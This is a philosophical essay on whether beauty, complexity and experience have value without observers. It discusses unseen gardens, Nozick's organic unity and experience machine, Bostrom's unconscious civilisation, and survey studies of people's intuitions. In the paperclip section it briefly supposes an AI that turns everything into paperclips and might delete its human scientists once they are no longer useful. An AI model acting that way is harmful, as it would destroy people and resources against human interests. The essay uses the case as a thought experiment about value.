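Fenner, in *Aesthetic Value and Gardens*, starts from Alan Goldman's theory that aesthetic value depends on how fully a thing engages our perception, feeling and thought, so that for a time it becomes another world. Fenner thinks gardens do this better than any other aesthetic form. A visitor hears water and insects, smells the foliage, feels gravel or uneven stone underfoot, and sees a view that changes with each step. She can work out the design, or study the plants as a botanist would. Fenner prefers to say that the garden absorbs the visitor, because she is an animal among other living things.

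He adds that people can see a painting without entering it, but someone must be able to enter every garden, even if only the person who tends it. The thirty-acre Garden of Cosmic Speculation in Scotland opens to the public one day a year, but somebody still has to enter it on other days to prune it.

Gardens also change, and Powell (2017), in *The Garden as Art*, argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to this. Kant described landscape gardening as painting with nature's materials, which encouraged people to treat a garden as a kind of picture. Powell sees gardening as an art that exists in time as well as space, because plants mature, seasons change and gardeners replant. He concludes that a garden is a singular work, unlike a novel, which exists in thousands of copies. Its identity is rather like that of a person or another animal, which can change a great deal and remain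 the same individual. David Cooper, who wrote *A Philosophy of Gardens*, sees no need for a new theory, since he considers the problems too similar to those about other artworks to be novel. Powell disagrees.

These features make an unseen garden odder than an unseen landscape. Mountains need no upkeep, but a garden soon stops being a garden without it, so one that no one ever sees would need gardeners who see nothing, presumably machines without consciousness. Much of what Fenner praises also happens in the visitor, including the tranquillity and the feeling of absorption. An empty garden would still have scented air and a path designed to slow people's steps, but nobody would be there to smell the air or walk the path.

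A garden is a less pure test of the value of beauty because it is also alive, and some people think that plants can flourish or fail in a way that matters even if they feel nothing. To find out whether this is affecting the judgement, we can imagine that the last man's maples are plastic but look identical to real ones from every angle. If blowing up the plastic garden seems to matter less, beauty does not fully explain why blowing up the living one seemed to matter.

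### Theories of beauty and the empty garden

The right theory of aesthetic value might seem to settle the value of a garden that no one will ever see. The dominant theory is aesthetic hedonism, which van der Berg, in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, defines as the view that a thing's aesthetic value is its power to please us in a certain way. Someone can hold this view without being a hedonist about welfare. It readily explains why beauty gives people reasons to act, since everyone has some reason to seek pleasure. It has more trouble with works such as Picasso's *Guernica*, which are painful to look at. Many hedonists respond by counting any experience that people value for its own sake, and their critics then ask what makes a harrowing experience valuable, if not pleasure.

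Aesthetic liberalism accepts that things other than pleasure can make an aesthetic experience valuable. In *Let's be Liberal*, Peacocke (2020) argues that an object's aesthetic value depends on whatever is valuable about a correct and complete experience of its sensory features, including what the experience teaches. A bleak winter garden might be valuable for what it teaches a visitor about loss.

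According to Matthen, in *Art, Pleasure, Value*, objectivists hold that good art deserves admiration in itself and that people's enjoyment of it is a response to that. He counts Moore among them. Matthen, a hedonist, finds it mysterious that an object could require admiration. He can recognise Andy Warhol's skill and originality and still be unmoved, and he can't see what norm he has broken. This is a fair challenge to anyone who believes in a duty to admire, but it has little bearing on the empty garden, where nobody is present to fail in that duty. An objectivist could drop the duty and still think it good that the garden exists.

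The other two camps can also hold that an unvisited garden is as beautiful as it would be with visitors. Monroe Beardsley, who grounded aesthetic value in experience, noticed that there may be magnificent natural landmarks that no one will ever come across, and that it would be strange to deny their beauty. Peacocke's solution is that such a landmark is beautiful because an experience of it would be valuable, whether or not anyone has one. A hedonist can say the same about the pleasure it would give.

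If a garden gets its value from the experiences it could provide, a beautiful garden that never provides any is still beautiful, but it doesn't make the world better. Similarly, a drug locked in a cupboard is still effective, but it cures nobody. Only an objectivist can conclude directly from the garden's beauty that its existence is good.

*A sensible experientialism?* (Grant 2022) sets out a theory that Grant admits to disliking. On this theory, beauty and imaginativeness make a work good in itself, the work's goodness makes appreciating it good, and how good the appreciation is determines how much artistic merit the work has. Someone who accepts this can explain artistic merit through experience and still believe that an unseen masterpiece is good in itself. Grant supports the middle step with the example of a parent seeing that her children are happy and healthy, which is good because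 their happiness is good. But the children's happiness is good for them whether or not the parent is watching, and a garden has no happiness. The example makes it plausible that appreciating good things is good, but doesn't show whether beauty is good when no one appreciates it.

Writers also use "possible" in different senses. Sidgwick was concerned with what it is rational to produce, so on his view a garden that someone might one day reach could be worth planting. If a visit would be worth 100 units and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, its expected value is 0.1 units. If no one could ever reach the garden, the expected value is zero. For Peacocke, the distance makes no difference, because an experience of the garden would still be valuable.

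### Filling space with gardens

Even on Moore's early view, beauty alone is a weak reason to fill space with gardens. On the earlier figures, a garden is worth 1 unit when empty and 100 with an admiring visitor. If building and tending a garden takes 50 units of energy and sustaining a visitor takes 5, a civilisation with 1,100 units of energy could have 22 empty gardens, worth 22, or 20 gardens with one visitor each, worth 2,000. Empty gardens would be the better choice only if each visitor used more than 4,950 units of energy, 99 times as much as a garden. One garden with 210 visitors would be worth even more, if crowding didn't spoil the experience.

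The figures are invented, but any others will tend to give the same result if they are consistent with Moore's claim that unseen beauty is worth very little compared with the enjoyment of it. Enough empty gardens may outweigh any given number of visitors, just as enough lives barely worth living outweigh excellent ones on the total view. But a civilisation with limited resources that can build that many gardens could usually do more good by putting people in them.

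The dying civilisation with its machines may be a case in which visitors are not an option, if it can leave behind gardens but no minds. In 1903 Moore held that if our efforts could produce nothing better than beauty, we would have a positive duty to make the world more beautiful. Sidgwick would see no point in doing so, and by 1912 Moore apparently wouldn't either. Someone who gives Moore's early view even a small chance of being right, and has no other use for the energy, has some reason to plant the gardens. They also have some reason not to level a splendid landscape on a planet that nobody will visit, if leaving it alone means giving up nothing else of value.

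A future containing only unseen gardens and landscapes would have no knowledge, friendship or pleasure, and no one whose life could go well. Someone who accepts the complexity of value can therefore count beauty as one of the things that matter and still rank this future very low. An advocate might argue that the gardens' intricacy is also valuable, but a civilisation of unconscious machines would be a better test of whether intricacy has value.

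Preferring beauty to bliss doesn't prevent tiling either. If the value of empty gardens adds up, the best plan is to find the design with the most beauty per unit of energy, perhaps a small courtyard of moss and stones, and build it everywhere. This plan requires each copy to be as beautiful as the first, which Peacocke's theory implies. She imagines a counterpart of Kehinde Wiley's portrait of Barack Obama in a world whose history contained one fewer dinosaur. The counterpart is a different painting, but a viewer would have the same kind of experience of it, so it has the same aesthetic value.

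Powell's account of gardens does not seem to solve this problem. It treats a copied garden as a second garden, much as a twin is a second person, but that affects only how many gardens we count and doesn't make the later ones worth less. The copies would also become different as different branches fell in different storms, but machines that can build a trillion courtyards can presumably control the weather in them.

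Moore's own description suggests a better objection. The parts of his beautiful world fit together, and its beauty belongs to the whole. A Vermeer repeated across a wall is wallpaper, and a galaxy of identical courtyards might likewise be dull as a whole, even if each courtyard is lovely. Repetition isn't always dull, since orchards and colonnades are often beautiful. But no one could take in a galaxy of courtyards at once, so the charge that variety only pleases an imaginary observer is hardest to answer here. If a single unseen garden is worth almost nothing, it is hard to see why the unseen pattern made by a trillion of them should be worth much more. Sending in visitors would restore most of the value, but a visitor who stays in one courtyard can't tell that the others are the same.

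## An intricate civilisation in which nobody is conscious

Nick Bostrom described a case that we can use to test whether intricacy has value apart from beauty or life. In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, and again in *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined "a Disneyland with no children", a technologically brilliant society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with nobody who is conscious or whose welfare matters.

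Bostrom thought that competition might produce such a society gradually. Suppose people have learned to copy human minds into computers and to take the copies apart. A firm that needs arithmetic done can then buy the service from a specialist module instead of running a whole mind. If standard modules are cheaper, minds that do everything for themselves go out of business. In the end there may be only modules trading with one another, none of them anything like a person. Bostrom allowed that a mind like ours might be the most efficient way to bundle these abilities, but he saw no strong reason to expect it.

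This story is sad because people disappear in it, so it is fairer to imagine that the society developed on lifeless planets and displaced nobody. It has factories, markets and telescopes, and no two of its planets are alike. Its machines correctly prove hard theorems. The complaints about repetition and illusion therefore don't apply, but the society contains no pleasure and no one for whom anything could go well.

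A hedonist would say that the society is worth no more than the bare planets were. A preference account implies the same only if wanting something requires consciousness. If it doesn't, modules that plan and trade may get what they want millions of times a second, and the society could be one of the best imaginable. Bostrom stipulates that nobody's welfare matters, but someone with this view can reply that the stipulation is impossible. Objective list theorists have to decide whether an unconscious machine that proves a theorem knows that the theorem is true. If knowledge and friendship require consciousness, the society has very little of what is on the list.

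### Value as organic unity

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick offered a theory on which the society ought to be worth a great deal. He proposed that a thing's intrinsic value is, for the most part, its degree of organic unity, which depends on how diverse its parts are and how tightly it unifies them. If two things are equally diverse, the more unified one has more value, and if they are equally unified, the more diverse one does. It is hard to have a lot of both, because diverse material is harder to unify. (Moore's principle of organic unities is a different idea.)

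Nozick started from rankings that he thought people already make. *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) reconstructs his argument as an inference to the best explanation of these rankings. People admire paintings that bring many forms, colours and themes together more than monotonous ones. They prefer Newton's physics to Kepler's laws because it explains more with one theory. They also rank people above other animals, animals above plants, and plants above rocks. Organic unity would explain all these rankings. Nozick didn't think it explained all the variation in intrinsic value, but he would have been more than happy with 90 per cent, and he thought even 60 per cent would be a good start.

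On this theory a crystal has little value. Its lattice fixes the place of every atom, which makes it very unified, but its parts are nearly all the same. A random heap of rubbish also has little value, because its contents are diverse but nothing holds them together. Nozick remarked that a heap just lies there, whereas an organic unity does something to keep itself going. A garden should rank well above both, since its trees shade the moss, its roots hold the soil, and its paths connect one view to the next.

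A block of hedonium is harder to rank for organic unity. Like the crystal, it consists of one small unit repeated. Each unit has parts that work together to produce pleasure, but without memory, perception or planning it has little to unify. Nozick could rank the block below the garden for organic unity and still value its pleasure separately, since he allowed that things other than organic unity have value.

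To go beyond this rough order, we would need a way to score diversity and unity and a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the crystal scores 10 for unity and 1 for diversity, the heap scores the reverse, and the garden scores 6 for each. If we multiply the scores, the garden gets 36 and the others get 10. If we add them, the garden gets 12 and the others get 11. A slightly worse garden, with 5 for each, would still come first if we multiplied, with 25, but would come last if we added, with 10. Nozick gave no scores and no rule for combining them, and both rules fit what he wrote.

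*The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* objects that Nozick never defined organic unity precisely and gave little evidence that people's rankings follow it. Its author prefers films with simple storylines, and dislikes the implication that some human lives are worth more than others because they unify more. Nozick left the definition loose partly because he thought unity takes different forms in different realms, and he accepted that things from different realms often can't be compared. A garden and a block of hedonium may not be comparable, in which case the theory can't help someone choose between them.

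One of Nozick's own examples raises a further difficulty. The grooves of a gramophone record have the same structure as the music, but he held that the record needn't have much organic unity as a physical object, because the relations that unify the notes don't unify the grooves. This seems right, and a natural explanation is that a listener hears the notes as belonging together. If so, the measure depends on consciousness from the start, and a symphony stored in Bostrom's society has no more organic unity than the grooves do, because nobody there is conscious of the music.

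### Looking for a measure

Computer science has a precise measure of complexity, but it gives the wrong ranking. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of it. A program for a crystal can be short because it only has to describe one cell and repeat it. A random heap has no pattern, so its program has to list every part, and the heap ranks highest.

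*Complexity based moral values*, a LessWrong post, suggests that many moral intuitions follow some rough notion of complexity. This would explain why happiness from complicated experiences seems better than happiness from a wire and a battery. One commenter observes that pursuing complexity, taken at face value, would mean pursuing entropy. A reply adds that maximising a person's entropy would mean heating them to the highest attainable temperature or throwing them into a black hole. There is also no general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity.

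The post's author wants a measure of complexity that is low for both noise and simple regularity, and high for certain patterns in between. But the author's example of encrypted Shakespeare shows how hard such a measure is to define. The text looks like noise to anyone without the key, yet we would call it complex once we knew what it was. A critic suspects that the proposed measure counts only the information its author finds interesting. If so, it can't explain why we find some things interesting and others not.

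Charles Bennett's "logical depth", which is roughly how long the shortest program that produces an object takes to run, does better, since it is low for both crystals and noise. But a dead planet engraved with the best move in every possible chess position would have enormous depth, because a short program could in principle produce the list but, as far as anyone knows, would take an extremely long time to do so. If nobody will ever play chess, it is hard to see why this planet should be better than one covered in random scratches.

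Perhaps complexity is only a by-product of what people value. In the discussion of *Complexity based moral values*, one critic compares complexity to consistency. True beliefs are consistent with one another, but you can make your beliefs consistent without making them true. Similarly, the things people care about tend to be complex, but making something more complex needn't make it better. The critic also imagines a pill that would make your happiness depend on an elaborate and arbitrary mathematical function, more complex than what it depends on now. Few people would take it. Even someone who thinks human values have many separate parts can refuse, because valuing many separate things doesn't imply valuing whatever has many parts.

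### Would a universe of paperclips be dull?

In a 2009 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future not shaped by human values would almost certainly be dull. His main example was a paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He also described something closer to Bostrom's society, a machine that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He wasn't certain such a machine was possible, but he thought a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist.

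One reader found this almost totally wrong, arguing that nothing can turn a galaxy into paperclips without mastering science, nanotechnology and interstellar travel, which requires scientists, engineers and many other complicated things. The reader added that paperclips are no more boring than strands of DNA, and that living things have become very complicated in the course of copying DNA.

Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, develops the same thought. Machines with different software might compete, form partnerships and evolve. If no central authority enforced the goal, machines that spent a little less on paperclips and a little more on copying themselves would spread, until making paperclips was a leftover habit. Even under a central authority, some machines might go rogue, as cells do in cancer. *The Last Paperclip*, a short story, tries to make the best case that a paperclip-making AI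 would be good enough if all we wanted was for it to be "interesting", though its author doesn't recommend building one.

Some replies to Yudkowsky's critic were about how much science there would be. An AI might need only a few scientists, and could delete them once they had learned everything useful. Yudkowsky himself expected most such machines to explore for a while and then repeat the best method they had found. Another reader disagreed, arguing that the best search methods keep making occasional long jumps, as fruit flies and coastguards do. Neither side mentioned that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will eventually have reason to melt down its laboratories, when other metal runs out.

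Other replies accepted that such a civilisation would do science but denied that this mattered. One reader had come to think such a future worth very little after realising that he liked science for the experience of finding things out, which nobody there would have. In a similar argument about orgasmium, someone proposed imagining a magic button that produces the final result at once. This is a fair test, though the critic dismissed it as fantasy. If you think the paperclip universe is good because of the engineering, you should be sorry when the AI presses the button and skips it. If you don't mind, you were treating the engineering as a means to paperclips.

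The disagreement is partly about the word "dull", which can mean either boring to watch or lacking anything of value. The critic partly recognised this in complaining that Yudkowsky hadn't defined it. A film of paperclip machines conquering a galaxy would be gripping, so the critic was right in the first sense. But Yudkowsky meant that nothing in such a universe would be worth having, and its potential to make a gripping film doesn't refute that if nobody is there to watch.

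It is also easy to imagine such a civilisation as conscious without noticing. Arun writes that the machines might develop counterparts of love and friendship, and might wonder whether there is iron beyond the solar system, but is careful to leave open whether they have inner lives. The picture loses much of its charm if they don't. However, they might have them. One participant in the 2009 exchange pointed out that someone who had never met human beings might predict complicated social animals that were not conscious, and would be wrong. Yudkowsky put the chance that a paperclip maximiser would have something like pleasure and pain at "medium". If it did, the paperclip universe would no longer resemble Bostrom's society, and how the machines felt would matter to a hedonist.

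### Enough, needed, or only when experienced

People who say that complexity matters may mean that it is enough to make something valuable, that nothing can be valuable without it, or that it is valuable only when someone experiences it.

Bostrom's society challenges the claim that complexity is enough. It also exposes a weakness in Nozick's evidence. Ranking people, other animals, plants and rocks by organic unity gives the same order as ranking them by how conscious most of us think they are. Paintings and theories aren't conscious, but anyone who ranks them has looked at them or thought about them. So we can't tell from the familiar rankings whether people are responding to organic unity or to consciousness. Bostrom's society separates the two. It unifies more diversity than any garden, and perhaps more than any person, but nobody in it is conscious, and many people find it worthless.

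Nozick denied that a concentration camp is valuable, however highly organised it is, because its organisation serves to destroy organic unities. This reply doesn't apply to the unconscious civilisation, which destroys nothing. He also held that cherishing or celebrating a valuable thing joins a person to it and so creates a new unity. The civilisation presumably lacks unities of this kind, but their absence would remove only some additional value. A more promising reply is that a conscious mind is itself an exceptionally tight unity of sights, memories and plans. Even so, it is unclear why a few planets of well-coordinated modules couldn't make up for the lack of such a mind, unless consciousness also matters for some reason other than its unity.

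The reaction to the society may not be fully reliable. Disneyland seems pointless without children because it was made for them, but people don't think a glacier is pointless without skiers, since it wasn't made for anyone. Some people would also slightly regret the loss of the society's telescopes and proofs if meteorites destroyed it. The case is therefore better evidence that complexity alone can't make a future splendid than that complexity has no value.

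We can't use this unconscious civilisation to test whether value requires complexity, because the society has plenty of it. For that we need something simple and good, such as the relief when a toothache stops. If this relief counts as complex because it depends on an intricate brain, then hedonium counts as complex too, because it needs whatever machinery it takes to feel pleasure. In that case, requiring complexity wouldn't rule out hedonium.

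The view that complexity matters only when someone experiences it and the hedonist view that it never matters in itself both fit this case well. To choose between them, we could imagine a conscious traveller visiting the society and compare her with someone who feels just as much pleasure in a bare white room. If her visit is better, and the difference isn't due to something else such as friendship, then experienced complexity has some value. But she would see very little of the society and understand even less. The parts she never encountered would add no value, so nothing would be lost by not building them.

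### What a believer in unseen beauty should say

Moore thought in 1903 that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one even if nobody ever sees either. Someone who agrees can't dismiss Bostrom's society on the grounds that nobody benefits from it, since nobody benefits from the unseen beautiful world either. If the machines build graceful bridges or find elegant proofs, someone with Moore's view should allow that these things add a little value.

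But she has no reason to value the society for being intricate. A simple crystal can be beautiful, and a warehouse full of computers can be ugly even though it is extremely complex. If the society's factories covered a splendid mountain range, she should think the planet was better when it was empty.

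## A perfect garden inside an experience machine

Bostrom's unconscious society has real bridges and telescopes that nobody experiences. A simulated garden is the opposite case, because someone experiences a garden that doesn't exist. Suppose a woman lies in a tank while a machine stimulates her brain. Each morning she seems to walk among moss, maples and running water. She feels gravel under her shoes and notices that one tree has reddened since yesterday.

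In *The Experience Machine*, a short section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked whether anyone should want a life like hers. His machine can supply any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then wake for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Inside, you believe everything is really happening. Nozick told readers to ignore the question of who would maintain the machines, and not to worry about people who need their help, since everyone else can plug in too.

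Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in, and he suggested three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. The machine also confines us to a world that people have made, without contact with anything deeper. He then imagined further machines to supply what the first one lacks. One would make you brave and kind before you plugged in, and another would produce in the world whatever results you would have achieved. He was most disturbed that the machines would be living our lives for us.

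Nozick returned to the subject in 1989, this time asking whether to enter the machine for good. He pointed out that few of us would wish our children a happy life in which critics laughed at their art, their partners were unfaithful and their own children detested them, even if they never found out.

The fact that we would not plug in doesn't prove that anything besides experience matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that those who don't are making a mistake. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. In the version that Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out, most reasonable people say they prefer reality even setting aside their responsibilities to others, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. To reach a conclusion about value,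 we must also infer that so many people care about reality because it is worth caring about. A hedonist can challenge any of these steps.

### A garden with no soil

Suppose the woman in the tank has a twin who walks through a real garden and feels exactly the same. A hedonist would say the two are equally well off. Moore would have disagreed, since on the earlier figures the twin's visit is worth 100 units and the woman's illusion only 9.

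On a preference account, the twin is better off if they both want a real garden, and not just mornings that feel like this. Most philosophers think preference accounts escape Nozick's objection, but Bramble (2016) questions this in *The Experience Machine*. One difficulty is that a minority of people would like to plug in, and a preference account implies that the machine would be good for them. Nozick himself thought that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, and that we desire it because it is important.

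An objective list theorist has to decide which goods the woman lacks, and beauty may not be one of them. If the aesthetic value of a garden depends on what it is like to experience its sensory features, as Peacocke's theory suggests, the simulation seems to have as much of it as the original. Current technology already makes this plausible in some settings. Tomasetig, Maravita and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetic experience in the physical and immersive virtual space*, found that people's aesthetic experiences in a physical space can be comparable to those in an immersive digital copy of it. Moore could accept that finding, since he thought the real garden mattered for a different reason.

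She clearly lacks knowledge. She thinks the maple reddened because the nights were cold, when in fact a program changed its colour. But we could tell her that she is in a machine. She would then be like someone watching a film, with no false beliefs about where she is, and she could admire the garden as the work of whoever designed it. She would still have no living plants around her. Some people will mind this a good deal, but telling her would remove the deception, which was much of what seemed sad about her life.

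Nozick's objection that the machine limits us to a world made by people is weaker for gardens than for other things, since people make real gardens too. Real gardeners do, however, have to deal with moles and late frosts, which nobody planned. Nozick allowed that the machine could include a random device, but it could only choose among alternatives that someone had selected in advance.

### Alone in the garden, or in company

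If a whole civilisation moved into simulated gardens, it would matter a great deal whether people were there together or each alone with friends who were only appearances. *Replication Ethics* (2017), which discusses a hypothetical case of emulated people living in an isolated computer, raises two doubts about the solitary version. It may be impossible to simulate the experience of dealing with other people without simulating the people themselves, and some would say that a life based on such deception has no value at all.

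If the first doubt is right, the woman isn't alone in the garden, because any friend who stayed convincing for a lifetime would also be a mind. The second doubt goes too far. A toothache caused by the machine would be bad for her even though she had no tooth in the simulated garden, so it is hard to see why her pleasures there should count for nothing.

In the shared version, the machine gives everyone a coordinated piece of one illusion. Nozick thought this might be less objectionable but still objected, because we want actuality as well as sharing. Yet much of his case no longer applies. A man who plants a simulated maple where his wife will see it has really done something for her, and he may really be kind. Nozick also thought that people on the machine would make no choices, but people in the shared garden can choose if it responds to what they do. They still lack contact with anything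 outside the program. A couple could be happily married for fifty years without knowing anything about stars or actual maples.

### Asking people whether they would plug in

Nozick relied on readers' reactions to his 1974 story, and philosophers have since studied such reactions in surveys. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers reports giving the story to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students in 2012. Of these, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality, but about a third of those 66 seemed to ignore part of the story, for example by assuming that the machine might break down. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople who chose it.

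Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were just attached to the life they already had, a tendency known as status quo bias. In a study published in 2010, he asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their life so far had been a simulation, and to decide whether to leave it. About 24 students received each version of the story. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose to leave when the story gave no details of their real life. Only 13 per cent chose to leave if they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent if they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In another version, where life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59 per cent chose to stay.

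With groups this small, the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. The 13 per cent figure is also easy to misread, because people can dislike prison whatever they think of simulations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the figure with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine, but doesn't mention the prison.

Reversing the story also reverses the status quo bias, since the machine is now what people are used to. Weijers tried to remove the bias instead. In his version, a stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened inside. He must now choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Of nearly eighty students, 55 per cent said that the machine would be best for him, while only 16 per cent of another group said they would enter Nozick's machine themselves.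 Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points of this roughly 40-point difference to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to removing the status quo.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people had been objecting to tanks and electrodes. Someone who took the pill could walk through a real garden in a state of ecstasy that Moore would call unsuited to its object, but her beliefs about the maples would still be true. The increase is weak evidence about attitudes to simulated gardens, because nobody who takes the pill has to give up a real one.

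Another explanation of De Brigard's results is that students didn't want to lose the people they knew. Basil Smith argued that this is a reasonable wish to keep something valuable, not a bias. Weijers later tested how much relationships matter to people's answers, using Americans he recruited online. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said they should accept a permanent place in a machine where they would meet nobody real. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of them said they should accept, although they too would meet only simulations.

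Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. The evidence isn't quite that clear, because staying behind without friends would be lonely, and a hedonist could leave just to avoid the loneliness. Weijers also describes a purer test, but only as a thought experiment. Everyone else is gone, and you can stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that continues your old relationships, with equal pleasure either way. Weijers expects people to choose the machine for the company. Routley's last man would face the same choice if his walled garden contained such a machine.

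### What is left of the inference

Nozick's argument depends on concern for reality being the best explanation of why people refuse the machine, but it no longer seems to be the whole explanation. Details that shouldn't matter change many people's answers. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds risk aversion to the possible causes. The fact that most people would refuse the original machine is therefore a much weaker reason to reject hedonism than philosophers used to think.

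But hedonism doesn't explain the answers well either. If De Brigard's students had cared only about pleasure, most should have left for Monaco, but half stayed. The majority who chose the machine for Boris need not be hedonists. His life there would be far more enjoyable, and as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, someone can value reality and still think that this much extra pleasure is worth more.

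Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three chose the real life for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought that life there would be safer or more pleasant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the study is badly flawed because nobody could answer that the two lives were equally good. Leaving out that option was a mistake, but Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the seventy-three said that the choice made no difference.

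A more serious difficulty is the "freebie problem" described in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (2018). It affects any version in which the two lives are equally pleasant. Suppose a hedonist is 99 per cent sure of hedonism, and thinks that if she is wrong, reality would add 10 units of value to Boris's life. Choosing the real life has an expected benefit of 0.1 units and gives up no pleasure, so she should choose it too. Nearly everyone could therefore prefer reality in Rowland's story while thinking that it adds almost nothing to Boris's life.

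The experiments don't show how much reality is worth, which a civilisation with limited resources would need to know. Suppose, as before, that a real garden uses 50 units of energy and a visitor uses 5, and that a simulated garden uses only 1. If each garden has ten visitors, 1,100 units can support 110 people in real gardens or about 215 in simulated ones. A real visit would have to be worth about twice as much as an equally pleasant simulated one to justify the real gardens. If each visitor wants a garden to herself, the same energy can support 20 people in real gardens or 183 in simulated ones, and a real visit would have to be worth about nine times as much. Moore's figures would favour the real gardens in both cases. Someone who values reality only as a tiebreaker would simulate all the gardens, as a hedonist would.

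### Singing in a hollow square

So far the woman has only looked at her garden. Some aesthetic goods seem to consist in making something with other people. The main example in Cross's *Social Aesthetic Goods and Aesthetic Alienation* (2024) is Sacred Harp singing, a kind of American choral singing that began in eighteenth-century New England and is named after an 1844 hymnal. Singers read notes whose shapes stand for "fa", "so" and "la". There is no audience, and the trebles, altos, tenors and basses face one another around a hollow square and take turns leading from the middle.

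Cross argues that the singers value more than their own pleasure. They value being part of a group that makes something beautiful that none of them could make alone. They also value keeping alive a tradition they inherited and will pass on. He calls these social aesthetic goods, and thinks an aesthetic life without them is poorer in the way that a life without friends is.

One could object that fellowship is a social good that only happens to accompany the music, since people who can't play might enjoy banging on instruments together just as much. Cross replies that singers don't care about the community separately from the singing, much as we value the trust and pleasure of a friendship for the way they go together.

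Cross criticizes aesthetic hedonism, whose ideal is the person who seeks the richest pleasures. For someone like that, the other singers are useful in the way good acoustics are. He thinks such a person can't fully join the group, just as a pure pleasure-seeker can't really be anyone's friend, and he calls this separation aesthetic alienation.

Aesthetic hedonists could reply that people can form a club for finding the best pleasures, but Cross doubts that this would be a true community, and most groups of singers aren't like that anyway. They could also say that some pleasures exist only when people share them. Cross finds this more attractive, but thinks it still leaves out the value of acting together. Or they could accept the alienation. A woman tired of her community's green Jell-O salad may feel alienated because she has noticed better food elsewhere. Cross agrees that exploring is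 good and that pleasure is a useful guide to it, but he proposes that pleasure is one of several sources of aesthetic value.

A hedonist who is ranking futures has an easier reply. She can value the singers' pleasure without wanting them to think about it, just as a doctor can want her patients to sleep without wanting them to think about sleep. Cross allows that hedonism might survive in this self-effacing form, so his argument counts more against living as a hedonist than against judging worlds as one. But the hedonist still has to say that nothing is lost if each singer is alone in a tank, hearing three simulated parts and feeling the same fellowship. This is the experience machine again, and the illusion is harder to dismiss here than in the case of an unreal maple, because the fellowship was supposed to be with other people.

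### Real singers in a simulated square

If sixty real people meet in a simulated square, much less is missing. They hear and adjust to one another, and produce a chord none of them could produce alone. Cross's examples suggest that people don't need to be in the same room. He counts making and sharing internet memes, often anonymously, as a communal practice, and notes that Sacred Harp singers pass on their tradition partly through mailing lists and social media.

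The simulation could still make the singing less valuable. If the program secretly corrected every wrong note, the singers would no longer be responsible for the beauty of the chord, and Nozick's complaint about machines that live our lives for us would apply. If it gave them false memories of learning the songs from their grandparents, they would have no tradition, though they could start one. Similarly, friends who tend a simulated garden have achieved something together if the plants can die from neglect. Moore found no separate value in making a garden, but on Cross's view the shared work could be one of the best things about it, even in a simulation.

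These goods can't be ruled out for tiling just because a choir needs several people singing different parts. Four copies of one digital mind, given suitable voices, could sing treble, alto, tenor and bass. Whether they would lack anything depends on why the community is valuable. Nick Riggle, whom Cross discusses, locates its value partly in people expressing their own sensibilities and appreciating those of others, and copies with identical tastes would have little to appreciate in each other. Cross puts more weight on losing oneself in a common project, where what people share matters more than what distinguishes them, so a choir of copies might have much of the value he describes.

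It would be an odd tradition, though. Sacred Harp singers argue about which songs to sing, because some find certain lyrics racist and others dispute the religion in them. Old-timers also teach newcomers. Copies who agreed about everything would have no such arguments, and they couldn't explore, in Cross's sense, unless someone was doing something unfamiliar.

A civilisation that wanted all this could copy the whole community instead of the singer. The method in *Replication Ethics* would work, since its isolated computers use the same random string for every emulation. The civilisation could simulate a community of sixty different people, including quarrels, newcomers and a few rival traditions in the next valley for them to discover, and run it a trillion times from the same starting state. No singer would ever meet a copy of herself. Social aesthetic goods make the smallest acceptable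 unit much larger than a block of hedonium, but they give no reason to make the copies of that unit differ.

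## Great music against any amount of simple pleasure

A choir takes far more resources to run than a block of hedonium, and on the total view we should replace the choir with hedonium whenever that would increase total wellbeing. Someone who loves music may reply that no amount of simple pleasure could be worth as much as Bach or Mozart. If that is right, a future of hedonium is worse than one with great music, however much hedonium there is. Philosophers have tested the claim on single lives and then on whole populations.

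### Haydn and the oyster

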